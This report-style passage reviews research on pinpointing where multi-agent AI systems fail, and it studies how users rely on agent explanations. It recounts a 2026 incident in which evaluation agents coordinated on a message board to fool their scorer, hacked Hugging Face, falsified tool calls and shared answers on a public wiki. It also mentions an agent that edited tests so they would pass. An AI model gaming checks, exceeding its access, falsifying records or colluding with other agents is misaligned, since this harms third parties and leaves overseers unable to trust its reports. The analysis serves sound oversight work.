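| What GPT-4o could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
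| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in step accuracy. This is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain was 13 percentage points, and GPT-4o still missed the step in about seven runs out of ten.

The drop is good evidence that inputs matter, because the investigator and the runs stayed the same. In the web shop run, for example, the summary with the claim that the test's total was outdated appears in step 20's input but not in its output.

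Mistakes near the start were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. When the mistake was in the first third of a run, GPT-4o found the step only 8% of the time, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors may show no effects until a later step fails, whereas later errors often leave clear signs, such as conflicting evidence.

### Whether there is one right answer

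These scores assume that each run has one correct answer, but experts do not always agree on what it is. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their three annotators with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_observed / D_chance,

where D_observed is how much the annotators disagreed and D_chance is how much they would have disagreed if they had assigned labels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators therefore disagreed about the step 36% as much as chance would predict, even though they had experience debugging such systems and could see the full traces. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper also says that the annotators divided the runs among themselves.

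The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. This makes the labels consistent, but it does not show that the rejected answers were wrong. In the bridge example, two experts could agree on everything that happened and still choose different steps. Some answers that these benchmarks count as errors may therefore be defensible. Most are probably real errors, since the experts agreed far more often than chance while GPT-4o missed most of the steps.

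Some newer work allows more than one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests how well a model ranks several possible failure steps, giving more weight to steps that more annotators agreed on. *ASCon* (2026) allows a run to have several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, have several acceptable answers. *DCFA* (2026) defends the search for a single decisive error, arguing that this error is the most useful one to repair. That is reasonable for a developer who has time for only one fix, but the earliest error is not always the easiest to fix.

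Many failures may have no point of no return. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs by agents that handle simulated airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. They looked for a change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right database, and found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. For these runs, the responsible step is by convention the one where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end.

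Such conventions can make a method look better than it is. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures with a confirmed point of no return, it did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly did better on other data.

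### Rerunning the system with a change

Both definitions concern what would have happened if the run had gone differently, so a rerun like the one planned for the web shop is an obvious test. Chen and colleagues supply a working copy of each system for such reruns. In their experiment, GPT-4o first proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The software then replayed the run up to the suspected step, changed the model's input to steer it away from the mistake, and let the system continue for three more steps. If the agent now behaved as expected, the researchers counted this as evidence that the suspected step was responsible.

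These reruns raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The gain may be small partly because reruns only help choose among the suspected steps, so they can't find the responsible step if it isn't one of them.

Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many runs might still fail for other reasons even after a good correction, and because random differences build up over longer stretches. They therefore tested only whether a change improved the agent's next few steps, not whether it would have rescued the run, as the first definition requires, or whether failure had become inevitable, as the second requires.

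### Models trained to find faults

Reruns can also produce training data. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave another model, DeepSeek-R1, failed runs and the correct answers. Working forward from the first step, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a small correction to each step without revealing the whole solution, and the system continued from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the error. They also inserted errors into successful runs. If a run then failed, they knew which step had caused it, although inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

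They collected more than 2,000 labelled runs in this way and used them to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Training gave partial credit for near misses. If the correct step was t* and the model answered t, its reward for the step was

exp(−(t − t*)² / 2),

which is 1 for the right step, 0.61 for a neighbouring one and 0.14 for one two steps away. Without the correct answers to the tasks, the trained model found the step in 37.3% of the Who&When runs from generated teams and 20.7% of those from Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%.

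Other systems also improved by 4.8% to 14.2% when they retried tasks they had failed using AgenTracer's explanations. This is useful evidence because it does not depend on whether an expert would have marked the same step.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced AgentLocate, which trains a model, the judge, to name the agent and the step at which a run went wrong. After the judge gives its answer, three evaluators examine the same run and give their own, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The software adds up the confidence behind each answer. If two evaluators choose step 3 with confidences of 0.5 and 0.4, and the third chooses step 8 with 0.8, step 3 wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The researchers then fine-tune the judge on these results and the evaluators' reasons.

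AgentLocate found the step where things went wrong in 38.1% of test runs from generated teams and 16.7% of those from Magentic-One, using a 7-billion-parameter judge that read whole logs. Accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose to 37.5% when the judge read their logs step by step. But that test set was only 40% of 58 runs, so the improvement amounts to about five runs.

Xia and colleagues also tested AgenTracer, and its step accuracy on the generated teams was at most 11.9%, below the 37.3% its developers had reported. Xia's team used different base models and only some of the runs, which may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues had also failed to reproduce AgenTracer's published results. Until someone reproduces them, the lower figures are a reason to treat its reported advantage with caution.

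Models often blamed agents that check facts or retrieve information late in a run. Xia and colleagues say this is because earlier mistakes often first become visible there. As in the bridge example, blaming the verifier is a mistake under the decisive-error definition but may be correct under Chen and colleagues' definition.

### Results by October 2026

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy in its comparison of published results on Who&When, at 50.0% for the generated teams and 32.8% for Magentic-One. The method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then works backwards from the wrong answer. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. From these it selects up to four suspect steps, and a model predicts, without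 rerunning anything, whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

These results came from GPT-4o. When Liao and colleagues substituted newer models with public parameters, step accuracy fell to about 40% for the generated teams and to between 24.6% and 29.3% for Magentic-One. The method may suit GPT-4o particularly well, so the drop does not show that newer models are generally worse at finding the faulty step, or how well the strongest commercial models of 2026 would do. *FALAT* (2026) also found that larger models alone did not reliably solve the problem, and that a structured search through the run improved a stronger model's results.

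Selecting what the model reads also helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing irrelevant details from the logs raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, and the best combination of methods found the step in 50.0% of runs. The filter was designed to keep the context in which each agent acted, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with TraceElephant, where longer traces gave better results. An investigator may do best with a complete record and a good way to search it.

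### Reasons and unnoticed failures

Even a correct attribution does not explain why the model made the mistake. The experts who labelled Who&When also wrote a reason for each failure, but these reasons describe what was wrong with the step, not what inside the model caused the mistake.

Attribution also starts only after someone knows that a run has failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) separates the questions of whether an agent failed, why it failed and when failure became inevitable, and warns that agents can fail silently. The benchmarks don't address the first question because their tasks come with known answers or tests. The web shop run would look like a success because all the tests passed.

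Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect silent failures by comparing a run's activations with those from runs known to have succeeded. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.787, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.640 for a rule based only on transcript length. Its score fell to 0.624 for failures in which no tool had reported an error. Asking a language model to judge the runs did not help, because it called 99% of them failures. They suggest using the detector to decide which runs people should review first, since many of its alarms would be false if failures were rare. The detector also requires access to the activations and a set of runs already confirmed as successful. The web shop's programmer has neither, and the agent changed the test that should have warned her.

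## What one large investigation could and could not reconstruct

The cause of a failure is even harder to find when hundreds of agents influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them began exchanging messages, and between 11 and 13 July some broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. It then let three outside researchers study the agents' records.

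### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risks. They agreed with OpenAI to cover the period from 26 June to 13 July and to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

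The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the main message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. Many were millions of tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all.

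GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators had it search all the transcripts for twelve types of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model worked through each transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked some of the underlying text themselves, but the model's write-ups alone came to over a thousand pages.

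The transcripts the investigators first received were a poor basis for conclusions. OpenAI had chosen this set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

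OpenAI then supplied a new set of 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. This time the investigators identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, and the exact action that produced 93 of them. If only 95% of all the messages had authors who could be identified this way, a sample of 100 would include 99 or more of them about 4% of the time, so the transcripts probably cover nearly all the agents that wrote on the board. The test could not detect messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though other searches suggested there were few.

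The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by checking its computer's clock. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 200, they placed step 150 at 14:10. They tested this method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but in one stretch with few known times it was about nine hours.

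### What the agents did and the reasons they gave

The sequence of events is the best-supported part of the account, because the investigators could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started the main board by asking for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the software that scored the tasks, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

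The agents' motives are less certain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the inquiry's results, described the goal as stealing solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. When Sol had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

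Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers to their tasks, but they spent days looking for ways to make those answers seem legitimate. Their writing shows that they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Someone who knew only what the agents did to Hugging Face would have had little chance of guessing that a false belief about grading led to it.

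Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In checks of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded it was supposed to hack Hugging Face. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to. Even if the search missed half of such cases, they would be very rare.

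At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their own records. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. Sol found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans, although some agents wrote innocent-sounding descriptions of harmful changes to Hugging Face's code. All these findings about motives are based on chains of thought, which can leave out the real reasons for a decision.

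### Questions the inquiry left open

The agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board. According to OpenAI's report, the main model had also trained during a period when an earlier message board and internet access were unintentionally available. These accounts suggest possible explanations but do not show that this training caused the attack. OpenAI also removed some details from the published inquiry about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property.

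The inquiry also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, though there are signs that it was. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI describes a case on 12 May in which an agent could not reach a file it needed for a training task and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Estimating how common this behavior was would require a count of the runs in which agents had the same opportunity and did not take it.

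The inquiry has a similar gap within ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, but the investigators analyzed only those that used the message board. They could compare the agents that joined the attack with board users that didn't join, but not with the many agents that never found the board or ignored it.

The investigators also could not test what the main model would have done in other circumstances. This research model, which OpenAI had not intended to release, ran about 95% of the agents involved, and Sol ran the rest. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. With access, the investigators could have restarted an agent many times from the moment it found the board, with and without the messages about the attack, to see whether the example of other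 agents made it more likely to join. The transcripts show that agents mentioned their peers when they decided to continue, but not whether they would have stopped if alone.

A test like this would still cover only one agent's decision. Rerunning the whole incident would require hundreds of agents at once, and a small early difference might lead the group to a different project.

The answer to the question about ExploitGym has the same weakness. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues argue that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The behavior of the agent that started the board fits this account well. But nobody has shown that the agents would not have cheated if every task had been solvable as intended.

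### Altered records and a credulous reader

Agents had falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed better falsifications, but if so, they would have expected to find some of intermediate quality too, and they found none.

Even a small share of false entries makes traces less reliable. Tool calls are normally more trustworthy than a model's own account, but not if the agent can interfere with the software that carries out and records its actions. The message board may also have been altered, since OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed it much, because the attempts they saw to delete or edit messages all failed.

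The other threat to the evidence was Sol, the model that read it, which had taken part in the attack and tended to accept the agents' own view of events. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and described it as harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, that copy said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Wijk said the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous".

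Credulity affects some findings more than others. A reader who believes an agent's excuses can still correctly establish whether it posted a message at a certain time, because that is fairly easy to check. But when judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone, a credulous reader will miss the cases where the deception worked. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore one of the least secure in the inquiry.

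Sol also made ordinary mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators found only in follow-up work. These errors are unsurprising, since models often fail to find the faulty step even in the much shorter runs used as benchmarks.

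The investigators adjusted their instructions to Sol, asked it to review some of its conclusions, and compared samples of its work with the transcripts. They combined two categories of message because the model could not reliably tell them apart. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, so they also used paraphrases, which they put in curly brackets. They marked the parts they did not understand. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, but that without AI the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

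They also say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the inquiry, but he expects this will probably change with future models. Investigators could reduce the risk by also using a model from another developer, which would be less likely to share the same biases. They could also plant known examples of misconduct in some transcripts and count how many the model reports.

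### Agents on a public wiki

Without help from OpenAI, outsiders have also found traces of agents working together. collusion.wiki presents about 18,000 posts that AI agents made on the public internet, mostly on a little-used German wiki. The agents appear to have been answering timed questions that required web searches. Many of them received the same questions, so they used the wiki to share answers and find out which questions came next. In one week in June, they made around 13,000 edits.

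The people who found the posts attribute them to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the examined edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits to the pages from internet addresses registered to OpenAI also began on 21 June, and the agents nearly stopped posting the next day. The evidence as a whole is fairly convincing, although anyone could fake a name. The people who found the posts believe that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

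The investigators could work out much of what the agents were doing, because the agents had to write clearly enough for one another to understand. But the investigators had no access to the agents' chains of thought, and they do not know whether the agents were in training or taking a test. They can show that agents shared answers, but have much less evidence of whether the agents knew this was against the rules.

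Anyone can download the posts and repeat their analysis, which is one clear advantage over the Hugging Face inquiry. Outsiders cannot do this with the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, so they have to trust three people's reading, which depended heavily on Sol's own reading. The wiki posts are further evidence that the behaviour on the ExploitGym board was not an isolated case. According to collusion.wiki, the final reports on the Hugging Face incident do not explicitly mention the wiki.

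### Independence and OpenAI's account

OpenAI decided when the investigators could come in, what period they could study and which records they could see. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators accepted no payment apart from the free credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They stand by those conclusions but, to their credit, acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. A regulator or court would probably not consider such an inquiry fully independent.

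In the article that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said that the inquiry covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considered the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set "an important precedent for the industry". Both sides have a point, because OpenAI gave outsiders over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data, but it could have refused to do either.

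OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It covers a longer period and describes the attack as a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve their tasks, in a setting without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The investigators did not see this report in advance, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The two accounts differ in some details. Wijk and colleagues write that one agent found two working sets of Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. The two counts may cover different things, but no one was assigned to reconcile them.

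OpenAI also reports that its staff noticed part of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using an improvised message board, and decided the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In this case, the staff had an accurate record of what the agents were doing but did not recognise what it might lead to.

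### Proposals for investigating incidents

Before the inquiry began, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and why, look for the causes in training, and check whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. The Hugging Face inquiry had only part of the access needed for this.

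| Access that METR proposed | Access in the Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Training again without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope |

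Retraining a model without part of its data is the most direct way to find out whether that part caused a behaviour, but it would be extremely expensive for the largest models. Searching the training records would cost much less and would at least show whether agents had been rewarded for similar conduct. Access to the main model might have cost even less. OpenAI had good reason to cut off access to a model that had just attacked another company, but it could have kept a copy in a secure setting for controlled tests.

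METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that shorter inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI show the risk of stopping too early. The Indian Express reports Cotra as saying that the team learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back after the first visit, they would have had to base their conclusions on transcripts containing less than a third of the activity.

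Companies do not have to follow METR's proposal. In an interview in the same Indian Express article, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, said he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such cases voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous AI models.

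## Whether explanations help users trust agents correctly

Few users of an agent could arrange an inquiry like the one at OpenAI. They usually have the result, a closing message and perhaps a plan or a summary of the agent's reasoning. From these, they must decide in a few minutes whether to accept the work. An explanation can make them more willing to accept it without making them any better at telling good work from bad.

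### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which may not match their trust. For example, the web shop's programmer may distrust the agent and still accept its edit because she has no time to check it.

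Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as trustworthy if it can meet a specific expectation, called a "contract". The web shop agent might be trustworthy under the contract "make the tests pass" and untrustworthy under "leave the tests alone". Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A programmer who trusts an agent because of its polished interface has unwarranted trust, even if the agent is good. To check whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring people's trust, making the system worse or better, and measuring again. If their trust stays the same, it didn't depend on how good the system was.

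Too much trust and too little can both do damage. As an example of too much, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mill operators who distrusted and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

A person's trust can also be right on average but of little use. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten, a user who is 90% confident in every result has well-calibrated trust, but she can't tell which results are wrong. Lee and See therefore also ask how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and whether it reflects what the system can do in a particular function at a particular moment.

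### What a useful explanation would change

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and gets 90 right. A user who accepts 80 of the results at random can expect 72 to be right and 8 to be wrong. If an explanation persuades her to accept all 100, she gets 90 right and 10 wrong. She has more results to use, but the share that is right is still 90%. If she was already accepting everything, the explanation would not change her results.

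A better explanation might lead a user to reject 6 of the agent's 10 wrong results and 9 of its 90 right ones. She then accepts 85 results, of which 81, or 95%, are right. She accepts 90% of the right results and 40% of the wrong ones. The difference, 50 percentage points, measures how well she tells right results from wrong ones, an ability that appropriate reliance requires. For someone who accepts everything, or accepts at random, the expected difference is 0.

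If each explanation takes 2 minutes to read, she spends 200 minutes reading all 100. If she then redoes the 15 rejected tasks by hand at 20 minutes each, she spends another 300 minutes, mostly on results that were already right. In return, she avoids six errors, so the explanations save time only if an undetected error would waste more than about 83 minutes. An error that makes a shop overcharge its customers for a week would easily exceed that, but a badly named variable probably wouldn't.

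### Experiments before language-model agents

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with about 100 participants per condition, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. In some conditions it also explained its answer, by highlighting words in the reviews or by showing a short argument written by a person for the law school questions.

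On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on that task were easy to spot.

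They also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A user who doubts a wrong answer must still find the right one. Similarly, if the programmer rejected the agent's edit, she would still have to fix the discount bug.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of displaying confidence, because everyone who saw the AI's recommendation also saw its confidence. For the reviews, the researchers had also corrected the AI's confidence scores using examples held back from its training. An agent's run usually has no comparable score, because the probabilities of single tokens do not show how likely the whole job is to be right.

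Explanations have sometimes helped people catch errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* mentions a medical model whose explanation showed that it treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts suspected that this pattern was spurious. They could compare it with what they knew because the explanation was a general rule rather than an argument for one answer.

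### Explanations and sources from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment with text from current chatbots. Its 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

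| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is what an explanation should do. A difference of 5 points is still far below the 50 in the example above.

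What is best to show users also depends on how often the assistant is right. When half of its answers were wrong, participants were right most often with sources alone, about 53% of the time. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 69% of the time with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. Accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time. People would probably reject fewer answers from a better assistant, but the calculation shows how quickly the loss of accuracy from rejecting correct answers grows as the assistant improves.

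Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Across all questions, clicking roughly doubled the time participants took. Those who clicked may have been more accurate simply because they were more careful people. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of chatbots' links.

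Accidental contradictions in the explanations also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A provider that made its model's explanations more consistent without making its answers more accurate could therefore make errors harder to notice.

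In interviews for the same research, nine participants treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answer. Some said this was because the explanations were written step by step. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, rejected this idea with good reason, since a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

### Watching an agent plan and act

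Users can only accept or reject a chatbot's answer, but an agent can show them its plan in advance and ask for approval at each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this involvement improves users' judgement. The study's 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight. The agent's original plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before and after the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither.

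Taking part did not improve participants' judgement. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted them as right if they trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other. In all four groups, participants were right about 50% of the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans would have been right exactly 50% of the time. For the flawed plans, participants were right between 3% and 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group.

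However, this measure is rather harsh. One of the "flawed" plans led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The plan for a trip to Japan was top-quality, but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Only 6% of automatic runs succeeded, yet people who trusted that plan counted as well calibrated.

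Judgements of the finished work are better evidence. In a currency exchange task, the agent's plan combined two transactions in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Every fully automatic run therefore failed, yet 52% of the participants who watched those runs trusted the result. Across all tasks, the groups judged the finished work correctly between 64% and 66% of the time and did not differ significantly.

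Participation did affect the agent's success rate, raising it on some tasks and lowering it on others. Correcting the agent's steps raised the success rate on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%. But when participants edited an already good plan for setting an alarm, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. Over all six tasks, the agent succeeded in 54% of runs without help and 56% when users took part in both stages. Those who took part also reported a heavier workload, including more mental effort and frustration.

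It is unclear which users need the most help. In this experiment, people who generally tend to trust machines were slightly worse at judging the finished work. Lee and See cite an older study that found the opposite, in which people with a more complacent attitude to automation detected 53.4% of its failures and the others detected 18.7%.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when they published, and their tasks were short and simulated. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to see. Control over the plan did not improve participants' judgement, but the experiment can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none, because every participant saw one.

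### How people supervise agents in practice

Outside experiments, many users stop checking individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

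Experienced users may turn off confirmation requests because they have tired of them and already stopped reading them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not lead to safe behaviour.

Anthropic favours another reading, that users learn when they can trust the agent and then supervise it differently. Its best evidence is that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

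The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. A user who must approve each action can refuse a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approval off, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so her interruption rate would rise even if she watched no more closely than before. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

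Approval rates don't show whether users trust agents correctly, either. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, cites a rate of 93% in a discussion of permissions for Claude Code. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 are harmful, a careful user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93%. A tired user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, including about 65 of the harmful requests.

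The two readings predict different behaviour. If users have learned what the agent can do, they should start checking again after it makes a serious mistake or when they give it an unfamiliar kind of task. If they are tired, their attention should decline as approval requests accumulate, however well the agent has performed. Anthropic did not test this, but it found that people were involved in 87% of the simplest tool calls made through its general programming interface and only 67% of those in highly complex tasks. This suggests that involvement falls in large part because approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. Anthropic's models classified the calls, and its researchers could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

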